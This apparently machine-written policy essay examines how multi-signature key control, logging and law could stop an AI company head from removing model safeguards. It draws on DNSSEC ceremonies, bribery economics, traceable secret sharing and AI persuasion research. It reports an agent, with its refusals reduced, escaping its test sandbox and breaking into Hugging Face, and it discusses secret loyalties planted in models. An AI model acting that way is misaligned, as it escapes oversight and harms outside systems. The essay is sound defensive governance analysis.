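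After that, ICANN planned to change the key every three years, but the officers could not travel during the pandemic. Remote attendance replaced face-to-face ceremonies until 2022. In April 2020 IANA revised its policy on making signatures ahead of time. Ordinarily no signature may expire more than 180 days in the future. If IANA has reason to doubt that it can hold the next ceremonies, it may now produce extra signatures and lock them away until they come within that limit. Verisign has to consent, and the managements of both organisations have to approve. This keeps the DNS running without the officers, but somebody has to guard the stored signatures.

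In 2023 IANA generated a new key but abandoned it because the manufacturer was ending support for the hardware modules that protected it, and the key would have outlived them. IANA moved to another manufacturer's modules and generated a replacement, KSK-2024. The replacement appeared in the root zone on 11 January 2025, resolvers could trust it automatically from 10 February, and it was to start signing on 11 October 2026 (Arends, 2026, *Root KSK Rollover 2026*).

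Three months before the change, the two available measurements differed widely. Wessels and Arends found that more than 95 per cent of the resolvers that send reports had the new key. Huston had tested users instead, and in April 2026 could confirm the new key for under 20 per cent of those behind resolvers that check signatures. He thought this improbable. His test depends on lookups that fail on purpose, and a failed lookup prompts the user's software to try another server, which muddles the result. When he added a further check, the share of users with confirmed trust fell to 12 per cent. Another 7 per cent showed clear distrust, and many of the rest were unclear, so after 15 months of publication nobody could say how many people would lose service.

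The logs of IANA's April ceremony include signing runs for backing out of the change as well as for continuing it, so the operator could have reversed it during an outage without first assembling three officers.

It does not seem to have needed them. Domain Brief's *Der Schlüsselwechsel der Root-Zone ist ohne größere bekannte Störungen angelaufen* reported no known major disruption in the first days after 11 October. An administrator reported that mail servers on Ubuntu 22.04 or older could no longer look up signed domains, so emails got stuck. The owner of a router found that its software recognised only the old key. ICANN announced on 15 October that the change had gone as planned and that it was assessing reports of affected systems, according to JPRS's *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), a notice from Japan's domain registry. These are early reports, and nobody has counted the users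 affected. Still, if four users in five had lacked the new key, the failures would have been impossible to overlook, so Huston was probably right to distrust his own number.

ICANN plans to revoke the old key on 11 January 2027 and remove it on 22 March. Some resolvers will keep it anyway. Wessels and Arends found that about 3.5 per cent of reporting resolvers still had the 2010 key, which ICANN revoked in 2019.

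IANA also has a timetable for replacing the key if it is lost altogether. It would discover the loss no later than the next ceremony, when Verisign would still have signatures for at least 33 days. IANA allows 48 hours to create a new key and at least 30 days for resolver operators to install it. That adds up to 32 days, leaving a margin of one day.

### What an AI company can copy

The AI company can adopt much of this directly. It can keep the key holders' smartcards in a building that another organisation runs, so that departing key holders have no card to copy. It can replace lost shares before it runs out of spares, and prepare a way to revert a key change before making it. It should also avoid tying its key to one manufacturer's hardware.

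Changing keys should be far easier for the company than for ICANN, which needed 21 months because it does not control the resolvers and cannot see most of them. The company owns its enforcement points and can use remote attestation to check which key each one accepts, so a month is probably enough. The leftover 2010 keys are still a warning, because a machine that nobody remembers to check could keep trusting an old key.

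The thousands of independent operators who run DNS resolvers also protect the root key, because if IANA published a false key, anyone could see it and refuse to install it. The company cannot reproduce this protection. An AI system may have only one enforcement point, in a room the company head pays for. Outsiders have to guard that machine because there aren't thousands of others to check it against.

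Signing in advance also works poorly for AI systems. IANA can store signatures for next year because it knows roughly what it will need to sign. But anyone who obtained a stock of signed orders to remove an AI system's safeguards would have root authority over it. The company could safely store only orders that halt the system or restore approved safeguards, and a single key holder can already give those.

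The largest difference is in what the key holders decide. The root key signs one kind of document, a short list of other keys, on dates that everyone knows months ahead. An officer at a ceremony checks that each step matches the script and doesn't have to judge whether the key should be used. The AI company's key holders have to judge whether removing the safeguards is wise, and a script can't help them with that. If the company head has chosen three of the five, the cameras will record three properly appointed people following the correct procedure to approve his order.

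## Bribery, coercion and collusion among key holders

A company head who cannot choose the key holders can still try to bribe them. He needs three of the five to sign before he can remove the safeguards, so he will look for the three who would accept the smallest bribes. If the five would sign for 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 million dollars, he would pay 7 million in total.

Under a 3-of-5 rule, a rival who wants to block an order, such as a repair, also has to bribe three key holders, which leaves too few willing to sign and again costs 7 million. In general, under an m-of-n rule, forcing an order through costs the sum of the m lowest prices, and blocking one costs the sum of the n − m + 1 lowest.

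| Rule | Cost of forcing an order through (millions) | Cost of blocking one (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1-of-5 | 1 | 31 |
| 2-of-5 | 3 | 15 |
| 3-of-5 | 7 | 7 |
| 4-of-5 | 15 | 3 |
| 5-of-5 | 31 | 1 |

If the most expensive key holder's price rose from 16 million to 100 million, the company head would still pay 7 million to bribe three of the five. Raising the cheapest key holder's price from 1 million to 20 million would double his cost to 14 million. A company that wants to make bribery harder should therefore start with whoever is easiest to bribe. Keeping the company head out of the group matters here too, because if he held a key in place of the 16-million key holder, he would pay only 3 million.

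The right of any two key holders to cancel an order changes the cost of both passing and blocking one. To get his order through the 72-hour wait, the company head has to bribe three people to sign and a fourth to stay silent, for a total of 15 million. Silence may be cheaper than a signature, though, because it is hard to prove why someone failed to object. A rival can block any order by bribing two people, for 3 million. A halt is cheapest, because it requires bribing only one key holder, for 1 million.

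### How exposure raises the price

A purely selfish key holder accepts a bribe only if

bribe > chance of exposure × loss on exposure

If a key holder sees a 20 per cent chance of being exposed for taking a bribe, and would then lose 10 million in earnings, fines and reputation, the company head has to offer her more than 2 million. If a court would also confiscate the bribe on exposure, she would keep it only 80 per cent of the time, so the minimum rises to 2.5 million.

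Each extra conspirator raises the minimum bribe the others would accept, because any of them may talk. If each has a 10 per cent chance of giving the secret away, the chance of exposure is 27 per cent with three conspirators and 34 per cent with four. If exposure would cost each person 10 million, the minimum bribe is 1 million for someone acting alone, 2.7 million each for three people and 3.4 million each for four.

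These figures are minimums. Many people would refuse any sum, and nobody knows in advance what the others would accept, probably not even the key holders themselves. The log alone does not expose a bribed key holder, because it records only that she signed, and signing orders is her job. Somebody also has to connect the signature with a payment, which could be a consultancy contract two years later or a gift to her university.

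The price drops sharply if the company head employs the key holder, because refusing him also costs her something. She now accepts if

bribe > (chance of exposure × loss on exposure) − cost of refusing

Suppose the person whose authority is being limited can dismiss a key holder, and she would lose 3 million in salary and company shares. If her expected loss from exposure is 2 million, signing leaves her 1 million better off even if he pays her nothing. He may not have to threaten her job explicitly. If his own security staff would investigate any complaint, she is also less likely to be exposed.

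An outside key holder can be just as dependent if her audit firm earns most of its income from the company. The company could pay all key holders from a fund filled in advance and run by an outside trustee, so that nobody's fee depends on her last decision. It should not give them shares. Contracts between the company and a key holder's employer are harder to deal with, and the company may have to exclude candidates whose employers rely on it.

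### Whether the briber gets what he paid for

Vote buying in political elections tends to work badly. *On-Chain Vote Buying and the Rise of Dark DAOs* (Daian, Kell, Miers and Juels, Hacking Distributed, 2018) gives three reasons: vote buying is usually a crime, a secret ballot prevents the buyer from checking how the seller voted, and the seller has no guarantee that the buyer will pay.

A company head who bribes key holders can check whether they kept the bargain more easily than someone who buys votes in a national election. If the log names the signers, he can see who signed. The company could hide the names by having the enforcement point collect encrypted answers and publish only whether three people agreed. In a national election, that secrecy would keep a buyer from knowing whether the people he paid had voted as promised, but in a group of five he can infer most of what he wants to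 know from the result. If he has paid three people and nobody else would have signed, a successful order shows that all three did. If the order fails, he knows that at least one of them did not sign, but not which.

Hiding the names would also prevent outside readers from seeing who approved the removal of safeguards, and slightly inconveniencing the briber doesn't seem worth that loss. A better way to make the briber unsure of getting what he pays for is to let a signer withdraw her signature at any time during the 72 hours. The company head would then be foolish to pay on Monday, since one signer could still stop the order on Wednesday, and the signer shouldn't trust a promise that he will pay on Friday.

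A smart contract can remove this distrust. The briber deposits money in the contract, which releases it only on receiving the promised proof, such as a signature on a particular text that still stands after the waiting period. Daian and his colleagues built a working example for CarbonVote, a poll in which Ethereum users voted with the ether they owned. Their contract held people's ether, voted with it as the briber wanted, and returned it with a share of a bribe fund. Such a contract is usually public, so others can see how many votes it bought, and those who run the blockchain may try to block it.

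### Rented keys and the "Dark DAO"

Secure hardware can hide a deal between a briber and a key holder. Remote attestation normally lets a key holder check what program the company's machine is running, but a briber could use it to check what program a key holder's machine is running. She would put her key into a program that signs whatever order the briber chooses but does not let him use the key for anything else. She would in effect be renting out her key on terms that both sides can verify.

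Hacking Distributed used the name "Dark DAO" for a hidden organisation made of many such machines. It would sign up sellers quietly and act only when it had enough of them. Perhaps nobody, including its founder, would know how many people had joined or how much money was involved. If only two of the five key holders joined, the scheme would stay inactive and nobody would find out, which removes much of the fear of being the only traitor. People could also use a Dark DAO to discredit a result by buying votes for the side they oppose and then revealing the purchase.

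The paper acknowledged two practical obstacles. In 2018 such a program would have needed a licence from Intel, which made the hardware, and flaws in the hardware could let one side cheat the other. Researchers showed that the second obstacle is real when they extracted attestation keys from Intel processors in 2025.

Cryptographers have studied bribery and coercion in electronic voting for decades. Benaloh and Tuinstra objected to systems that gave voters a receipt proving how they had voted, because a voter could show it to a vote buyer. Juels, Catalano and Jakobsson later showed that removing the receipt was not enough to prevent coercion, and designed a protocol meant to stop anyone from changing the result by coercing voters. The protocol needs either a trusted party to create the voters' keys or a secure procedure for creating them jointly. Daian and his colleagues argue that any system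 in which people make their own keys outside a trusted environment is open to vote buying.

Blockchains let anyone join, so they have trouble meeting that condition. An AI company with five known key holders can meet it by generating and keeping the keys in hardware security modules in another organisation's building. A key holder then could not move her key into a briber's program, but she could still go to the building and sign what he asked her to.

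### Tracing a share that somebody sold

The company head may prefer to buy shares of a key from their holders. With enough shares of the key that encrypts the weights, he could decrypt a stolen backup without sending an order to the enforcement point.

*Traceable Secret Sharing and Applications* (Goyal, Song and Srinivasan, 2021) describes a buyer who advertises on the internet and offers $100 for each share of a secret. The buyer asks for the shares in disguised form, for example encrypted so that only the buyer's reconstruction program can use them. A seller has little to fear with Shamir's method, even if the dealer who created the shares catches the buyer, because the dealer knows every share and could have produced the disguised version herself. A judge therefore cannot tell a real sale from a dealer's attempt to frame someone.

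Goyal and colleagues therefore give each share two parts. One contains a secret that only the key holder knows, so a dishonest dealer cannot forge evidence against the holder. The other is a share of a secret that only the dealer knows, which lets the dealer trace a leak. Their construction works only if recovering the secret takes at least four shares, so it would suit a 4-of-5 rule but not a 3-of-5 rule. To trace a leak, the dealer also needs the disguised shares that the sellers handed over, which she might get if the buyer is secretly her agent or if the police seize them. Goyal and colleagues describe tracing as a deterrent that cannot offer complete security.

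Boneh, Partap and Rotem proposed a more convenient model in 2024, and *Traceable Secret Sharing Schemes for General Access Structures* (Farràs and Guiot, 2025) extended it beyond simple m-of-n rules. In this model, a few corrupt key holders build and sell a "reconstruction box", a program that contains their shares and recovers the secret when its owner adds enough other shares. An investigator who gets the box can identify at least one of the sellers by running it on different inputs, without examining its code.

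The key split used earlier shows how this can work. The key was 11, the shares of key holders 1 to 5 were 2, 3, 14, 1 and 15, and all sums were modulo 17. Suppose a box contains two shares and takes a third as input. The investigator enters key holder 3's real share, 14, and gets 11. She then enters 15, which is one too high. The output changes by key holder 3's weight, which depends on whose shares are inside. If they belong to key holders 1 and 2, the weight is 1 and the box returns 12; if they belong to 1 and 4, the weight is 15 and it returns 9. The six possible pairs of sellers have six different weights (1, 15, 3, 9, 12 and 10), so the investigator can identify both sellers from two inputs.

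A careful seller can defeat this test. Baghery, Ebrahimi and colleagues (2025) point out in *Traceable Verifiable Secret Sharing and Applications* that the box could destroy itself after one use, or check each input and reject the false share. Goyal, Jain and Partap (2025) found in *Traceable Secret Sharing Revisited* that it is easy to build boxes that escape the tracing guarantees of all previous schemes. They proposed stronger definitions and new constructions that meet them.

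Baghery and colleagues prefer to tie each share to its owner's identity and have the software check that link whenever anyone uses the share. They apply this to decryption, so a company could learn which key holders helped to decrypt a file. This works as long as people use software that makes the check, but a company head who has bought three shares can combine them on his own laptop using software that skips it.

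Under a 3-of-5 rule, he would also escape every tracing scheme of this kind by bribing three key holders. They can recover the key among themselves and give him the result, so there is no box to examine and no share for sale. Research on tracing excludes this case. *Traceable Quantum Secret Sharing* (2026), which extends the method to quantum information, also considers only groups too small to recover the key. So tracing can help only against one or two people who sell their shares to an outsider.

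Signatures that identify the signers, such as the separate signatures recommended earlier, do work against a full quorum, because three people cannot sign an order without recording their names. But the names show only who approved the order, and a key holder who took a bribe can give the same reasons as one who honestly thought the security research was worth the risk.

### Paying informers

A company could pay conspirators to provide evidence instead of looking for it. Gong, Kate and colleagues (2025), in *Disincentivize Collusion in Verifiable Secret Sharing*, suggest rewarding the first person who proves that she knows the secret and fining everybody else. If three key holders were thinking of rebuilding the key, each would want to report the others first, so anyone who expected to be slower would do better by refusing to take part. The scheme makes no assumption about how the conspirators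 communicate.

The scheme assumes that enough key holders care about money. Gong and colleagues call a participant malicious if she may do anything, even harm herself. In a 3-of-5 group, their scheme deters collusion if at most one key holder is malicious, because the other two conspirators still compete to report first. With two malicious members, the third can join them, report first and collect the reward. The scheme then also fines the two key holders who did nothing, because it cannot identify which three took part.

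Gong and colleagues' scheme can avoid punishing the innocent by allowing only certain trios to act. In one arrangement, seven key holders form seven permitted trios, and every pair belongs to exactly one of them. If two conspirators report, everyone knows who the third was. This restriction makes the system less reliable, because only 7 of the 35 possible trios can act and three absences can be enough to stop all of them. The deterrent also fails if even one member is malicious. The arrangement is useless for a group of five, which has room for only two trios that don't share a pair, because one person would belong to both and could veto everything.

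Other designs also depend on mistrust between conspirators. According to an abstract circulated by the IACR (2025), a method called secret sharing with snitching works as long as the group contains no large coalition of people who trust one another. Three old friends, or three people devoted to the company head, might form such a coalition. *Breaking Omertà* (Kelkar, Ganesh and colleagues, 2025) studies cryptographic proofs that let a conspirator expose the others, but it also describes "smart collusion", in which conspirators use the equivalent of smart contracts. For instance, each could lock up a deposit that she would lose if anybody informed. An informer would then lose money if her deposit were larger than the reward.

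All these schemes depend on evidence, such as a leaked share, a box or proof that somebody knows the secret. Suppose the company head has dinner separately with three key holders and mentions to each a project he would like to fund and an order he hopes to see approved. They then sign the order through the proper procedure. Only the people at the dinners know what he offered. Nobody has leaked a share or rebuilt a key, so there is nothing to trace and nothing an informer can prove cryptographically.

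### Employers, terms and reports

Because the evidence may exist only in people's memories, the company needs rules about the people as well as the keys. No more than two of the five key holders should work for the same employer, since an employer of three may control all three signatures. The same limit should apply to countries, because a government can order everyone within its reach to sign. With at most two key holders in each country, no government can command a quorum, although it could still use two key holders to cancel orders.

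Key holders with different employers may still want the same thing. *DAO Decentralization* (Austgen, Fábrega and colleagues, 2023) proposes judging how decentralised a DAO is by how similar its members' interests are across a set of proposals. A company could assess potential key holders the same way before appointing them. If a professor, an auditor and a retired judge all put the success of the company's products above almost everything else, a single argument could persuade all three, even though their jobs make them look independent.

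Fixed terms have a drawback: a key holder in her final month has less to lose by taking a bribe, since she is about to give up the position anyway. The company could withhold part of her fee until several years after she leaves, and cancel it if somebody proves corruption. But if the chance of exposure is 20 per cent, withholding 1 million raises the smallest bribe she would accept by only 200,000.

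The key holders' names should be public. Keeping them secret would protect the key holders from outside criminals, who would not know whom to approach, but would give little protection against the company head, who can probably find out. Secrecy would also prevent journalists, colleagues and the board from noticing possible signs of bribery, such as a key holder suddenly buying a large house. The company can still keep home addresses, travel plans and the location of signing devices private.

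If key holders have somewhere safe to report an offer, the company head also takes a risk each time he makes one. Suppose he approaches all five, and the two who refuse each independently have a 50 per cent chance of reporting him. He then has only a 25 per cent chance of going unreported. Reports should go to a lawyer or regulator outside the company, who can suspend an order while investigating. The rules should protect the fee and position of a key holder who reports in good faith, even if she is wrong.

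The board could make accepting a bribe seem riskier by occasionally sending key holders fake offers. A key holder who cannot tell a real offer from a test has good reason to report both. Honest key holders may resent the tests, so the board should tell all key holders at the start to expect them.

### Threats

Unlike a briber, who has to pay when his offer works, someone who makes a threat has to act only when it fails. The company head can therefore threaten all five key holders almost as easily as one, so adding the lowest prices together no longer gives a sensible estimate of his costs. Threats also work on people with no interest in money. He might threaten to publish something about a key holder's past, sue her or ruin her husband's business. A criminal might threaten to hurt her children.

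Someone who threatens key holders needs proof that they complied, just as someone who bribes them does. If votes are hidden, he cannot tell who refused, so he does not know whom to punish. Hidden votes are more useful against threats than against bribes, but they also prevent outside readers from seeing who signed.

A duress signal lets a key holder deceive someone who is coercing her. Each key holder has two PINs for her signing device. The ordinary one produces a normal signature, and the other produces a signature that looks the same but contains a hidden warning. Every signature carries an encrypted field of the same length, so only an outside security team can tell whether it contains the warning.

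The enforcement point should appear to accept the order and start the 72-hour countdown, because rejecting the signature at once would show the person standing beside her what she had done. During the countdown, the outside team gets her and her family to safety, then cancels the order or asks two other key holders to object, so everyone else sees an ordinary cancellation.

This protection is limited. A coercer who knows about the two PINs can demand both, though he still has to trust her about which is which. He can also say he will carry out the threat if the order fails for any reason, and a frightened parent may then use the ordinary PIN. If the company head's staff maintain the devices, they may be able to read the warning, so another organisation has to maintain them.

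Government threats are harder to hide from because officials can detain a key holder for months and do not need to act in secret. Having key holders in several countries helps more against such threats than a PIN.

### Persuasion by AI

The company head doesn't have to break any law if he can convince three key holders that removing the safeguards is a good idea. Persuasion costs him almost no money, and the people he persuades have nothing to hide. It also works on people he could never bribe. If he convinces the key holder whose price is 16 million, he needs to bribe only the two cheapest of the others, and the total he pays falls from 7 million to 3 million.

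He can have an AI system make the argument. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with several groups of human persuaders in four experiments covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In three of them, participants rated their agreement with one of ten British policy positions on a scale from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI without being told which, and rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political. The conversations that aimed to persuade lasted a median of 14 minutes.

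| Human persuaders | Shift compared with the control group (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the debaters, after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The human debaters included four world champions. The debaters helped to choose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and could win £1,000. For the coaching, they practised against the AI and saw what it would have said in their own earlier conversations. No human persuader's estimated effect was above the AI's average.

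The AI's main advantage seems to have been volume. It wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, the number of checkable claims in a typical conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and the AI's lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Across the groups, the number of claims predicted the size of the shift better than the number of accurate claims did. People were also poor at noticing falsehoods, as the share of inaccurate claims had almost no relation to whether they felt their partner had made things up.

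The fourth experiment tested whether AI could change what people do. Participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity increased donations by 6.6 pence per person compared with the control group, and the AI increased them by 21.3 pence.

When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The effect on a new donation had also disappeared after about four and a half months. This fading would not protect the AI company, because its head needs the key holders to stay convinced only until Thursday morning. Nobody measured how much of the effect remains after three days.

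Key holders differ from these participants, who were online volunteers talking to strangers about questions they had no power to decide. A key holder reads the evidence over several days, can ask an expert and risks her reputation. The AI's lead over human persuaders was smaller among people who knew more about the issue, but it was still 5.4 points. The company head can also send AI-written arguments under his own name to people who already trust him, which the experiments did not test.

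The results on message length suggest a partial defence. The company head should have to make his case once, in a short written statement to all five key holders, and an outside expert should check each factual claim before anyone signs. The rules should ban private chats about a pending order. This would remove the AI's advantage in volume, but the AI could still persuade key holders, since even the slowed-down AI moved people about ten points more than the control conversation did. Key holders should also avoid asking the company's AI system for advice on the order, because the company head may be able to edit its instructions.

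## What AI developers, laws and agent systems do now

AI developers already use some of these controls, but mainly against thieves and ordinary employees. A developer may require a second engineer's approval before anyone accesses a model's weights, yet leave the head of the company in charge of both engineers. Most plans for limiting the head's own authority have not been put into practice.

### What Forethought proposes

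Forethought starts with models that have no safeguards. A developer could avoid training them or, if it needs them, require several people's permission to use them or offer them only through an interface that logs and monitors every use. A company head who cannot get such a model could still have one made, because any fine-tuning can produce a model that breaks its developer's own rules, and technical staff fine-tune models all the time in ordinary research. Forethought calls for more work on this problem and suggests two partial remedies for AI systems that help with research. They could carry out requests that might serve good or bad ends but log them, so that reviewers can later compare each request with the official duties of the person who made it. Or they could refuse such requests until several people sign off. Projects that use a lot of computing power would need more signatures and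 closer review. But removing the refusals from an existing model takes little computing power, so the company head's order might not trigger these extra checks.

Other proposals are meant to stop someone from planting a secret loyalty. Different human teams would control different stages of development, even after AI does most of the work, and more than one person would review all the code. Right after training, the developer would hash the weights, save the hash in several safe places and check regularly that the weights still match it. The hash would expose later tampering but not a loyalty planted during training, which the separate teams and the code review would have to catch.

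Forethought also wants a team of testers to try to break these protections under realistic conditions, both by trying to obtain a model without safeguards and by trying to insert a secret loyalty. In the example company, one tester should play the head of the company and use the head's real authority, because an engineer who would refuse a stranger might grant the same request from the person who sets her salary.

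One proposed rule is that AI systems in private organisations shouldn't help executives do anything that would weaken oversight by the board or shareholders. Under this rule, the model should refuse to help switch off the logging. But the company head can have a trained refusal removed, and somebody has to decide what the rule means in unclear cases. The rule's author gains too much power if the AI tries to work out what they intended, while a committee could seize power if the AI defers to it completely. Forethought has no full solution and recommends testing models on as many odd cases as possible. The danger from a committee is also a reason to let the five key holders approve or refuse listed orders but not tell the AI system how to interpret its rules.

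### Whether removable controls are worth having

A company head with enough authority could abolish most of these measures. One of Forethought's answers is that other people would resist. A government can't change the terms on which it buys an AI system unless the seller agrees. If a leader tries to take away other powerful people's right to information or share in decisions, they may together be strong enough to keep it, even if the leader has the formal power to remove it.

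Forethought adds that nobody knows who will be able to seize power, so everyone, including today's leaders, has a reason to want protection from that person. This argument is less convincing for the heads of leading AI companies, who have reason to think they could be that person.

The argument about resistance is stronger, but it works only if people notice a control being removed and have time to object. Suppose the company requires three signatures to remove safeguards, but the company head can abolish that rule alone. He then has to give two orders instead of one. He can explain removing the safeguards by pointing to the waiting customer, but it's much harder to explain why he had to abolish the signature rule first. If the first order goes into a log that outsiders read and takes effect only after 72 hours, he has to explain it while people can still stop him.

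### Orders to military and government AI

Forethought describes two ways for armed forces to keep one person from commanding too many autonomous weapons. The first keeps the existing chain of command. Junior officers each control a small group of machines, so a general who wants to use many of them has to go through human subordinates who might refuse. In the second, a large group of machines acts together, but several people must approve the orders it receives. Bigger changes of objective could require more approvals, and a court could have the power to veto unlawful orders.

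The second way is closer to the 3-of-5 rule and differs from the American procedure for nuclear weapons, where one person decides alone. The first way depends on officers recognising an unlawful order and being willing to disobey it. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* gives the example of South Korean commanders who did this during a constitutional crisis in 2024. Their refusal probably prevented something worse.

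Forethought would add a remote off-switch that humans control and that doesn't depend on a trained model responding correctly. It also wants armies to buy from several suppliers so that no single corrupted supplier could provide enough machines for a coup. Using different factories is not enough if they all design their weapons with the same company's AI, because that AI could corrupt them all.

Existing American rules are much weaker. According to Forethought, only a Defense Department directive governs autonomous weapons, and the government could withdraw it at any time. No specific rules cover general-purpose AI in the military. Forethought suggests using the defence and intelligence bills that Congress has to pass every year to set limits, such as requiring approval by several people and capping the autonomous force that one person can command.

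It also proposes logging all government use of AI, designating the logs as federal records, and automatically alerting a court or a congressional committee when an AI system behaves suspiciously. Companies that supply the AI often can't watch for misuse now because their government contracts forbid them to keep any data. Forethought accepts that such restrictions on government may slow its use of AI, and prefers those that reduce capability only slightly.

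### What developers' own rules cover

The research organisation RAND's 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights* defined five security levels for protecting model weights. The first should stop amateurs, the third should stop insiders and criminal hacking groups, and the fifth should withstand the highest-priority operations of the most capable states. Google DeepMind has used these levels in its safety framework to set how much protection models with certain dangerous abilities need.

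RAND's scale measures how hard it is to steal the weights, but the company head in the example doesn't need to steal them. A company could reach the scale's fifth level and still carry out his order to remove the safeguards, because he gave it through the proper channels.

In May 2025, Anthropic announced stricter protections for its newest model, including a rule that two people must authorise access to the weights. But the safety policy then in force was not meant to stop what it called sophisticated insiders, people who had, or could request, lasting access to the systems that process the weights. A chief executive could presumably request such access. In 2024, OpenAI described a similar rule requiring several people to approve the roles that gave access to stored research models. Both rules prevent an engineer from acting alone, but they would restrain the head of the company only if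 some of the approvers did not depend on that person.

Developers also have legitimate reasons to weaken safeguards. DeBardeleben (2026), in *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems*, describes a July 2026 test in which OpenAI told an AI agent to attack computer systems and reduced the model's refusals so that it would comply. The agent escaped the test environment through a previously unknown flaw and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face later reconstructed about 17,600 actions over several days, which the agent took without a human directing each step.

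Key holders who asked only about the testers' motives would probably have approved this test. They would also have needed to ask where the model would run, what it could reach from there and who could stop it. An order to remove safeguards should therefore name the machine, its network connections and the accounts that may use the resulting model.

DeBardeleben concludes that whatever proposes an action should not be the only thing that approves and audits it. He is writing about AI agents, which have no career to lose if they misbehave, whereas human operators know that an institution can investigate and punish them. That threat deters company heads less because they can often choose the investigator, so the principle should apply to them too.

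### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act sets detailed duties for "high-risk" AI systems, but they do not apply yet. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*, the logging duty starts on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, which include sorting job applicants and assessing credit. It starts on 2 August 2028 for systems under Annex I, which covers products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as machinery and medical devices. Whether the duty will cover the AI company in the example depends on what its system is used for.

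The European Commission's *Article 12* requires high-risk systems to allow "the automatic recording of events (logs)" throughout their lifetime. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-Keeping*, a law firm's copy of the article, the logs must help people identify situations in which the system could become a risk or undergo a substantial modification, follow its performance after sale, and monitor its operation. Removing the safeguards could well count as a substantial modification, so the log of a high-risk system should contain events that reveal it.

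Some sellers of security products claim that the law requires more than it does. XSOC Corp, a cryptography company, submitted *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* to a consultation by the Financial Stability Board, an international body that advises on financial regulation. The paper states that Article 12 requires logs to be tamper-evident, timestamped and verifiable by national authorities. Article 12 does not mention tamper evidence, and it requires the start and end times of each use only for remote biometric identification (recognising people at a distance, for example by their faces). A different article lets authorities see the logs on request.

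XSOC recommends hash chains, signatures and regular outside timestamps. This advice is better than its reading of the law, since Article 12 by itself would permit a plain log that the company head could have someone edit without being noticed.

Articles 19 and 26 require companies that supply or use high-risk systems to keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other laws provide otherwise. That may be too short for the example. If an employee reported the company head's private use of the model a year later, the company could already have lawfully deleted the log entries.

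The Act also contains a two-person rule, in Article 14(5), but it covers only remote biometric identification. If such a system matches a face in a crowd to a suspect, two competent people must separately confirm the match before anybody acts on it. Police, border and asylum authorities are exempt where the rule is disproportionate under national or EU law. The rule does not require two people to agree before somebody changes the system, and the two people who confirm a match can work for the same boss.

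*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that records of inputs, outputs, tool calls and errors are not enough when people and AI work together, because many serious failures come from unclear roles, poor delegation or oversight that nobody exercised. In the example, such records might show that the safeguards stopped working at 9:04 on Monday, but the board would also need to know who gave the order, who approved it and whether anyone objected.

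The Act's cybersecurity rule has a similar gap. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to resist attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter them. The head of the company that owns the system is not a third party, and is unauthorised only if the company has made rules that bind him.

### American laws and promises

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 requires large developers to publish how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised changes or transfers by people inside or outside the company. But it lets each company decide what counts as authorised. A company head who changed the weights alone would break published rules that required three signatures, but not rules that let him approve changes himself. The law also protects employees who report certain dangers.

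On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed a voluntary accord on advanced AI, the Associated Press reported. It provides for internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of the board. The auditor and the committee could both check a chief executive, since neither has to report to him. But no court can enforce the accord, so a chief executive who breaks it risks only embarrassment and the anger of the other signatories. The committee will also have little independence if he controls a majority of the votes that elect the board, as some technology founders do.

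### Agent systems that ask for signatures

Software for AI agents has advanced faster than the law, but not very far in practice. *HDP* (Dalugoda, 2026) cites a survey of 30 agent systems in use, only one of which signed its requests cryptographically. Without signatures, it is much harder to prove afterwards what an agent did. Several new designs would add them, and some would require more than one signature.

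*Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* proposes a signed record called an Accountability Proof Block. When an agent's behaviour drifts too far from its starting point and stays there, the system halts and collects evidence, including the time, the cause, the size of the drift and a hash of what the agent did. A registered person then decides whether to resume, refuse or reset the agent's limits, gives a reason, and signs the evidence and the decision together. The system can't forge the signature, and the person can't later deny the decision or change the evidence unnoticed. Changing the list of registered people also requires a signed record.

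In a stricter version, several people must sign the same text. The paper describes a test with three signers and seven situations, each repeated 1,000 times. The program accepted every record with enough genuine signatures and rejected the rest, including 2,000 trials in which an attacker had only one of the two keys needed and either forged the second signature or counted the first twice. This result was nearly certain in advance, since the program only had to verify signatures and count different names, but it shows that the code to do this exists. The paper leaves the use of this version for the most serious decisions to later work.

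In a test of repeated approvals, the program accepted the same approval 1,000 times in a row when it checked only that the approval was less than five minutes old. When it also kept a list of used serial numbers, it accepted the approval only once. A serial number in each order therefore prevents reuse only if the enforcement point also records which numbers it has accepted.

The paper describes its method as a way to hold people accountable, not to control access. If a registered person signs a harmful decision, the record is still valid. The company head could also be the only registered person.

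Human Delegation Provenance (HDP) tracks a person's instruction through a chain of agents. It turns the person's approval into a signed token that lists the intended task, the tools the agents may use and when the permission expires. Each agent that passes the task on adds an entry, and each new signature covers all the earlier ones. Any agent in the chain can check the whole token without a network connection. Dalugoda reports that this takes under two milliseconds for ten entries.

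Version 0.1 of HDP, which has published software, lets several people approve a task one after another. The second person issues a token that refers to the first person's token. Version 0.2 is planned to let any m of n people approve at the same time. Until then, HDP can't prevent key holders from learning their colleagues' answers before deciding.

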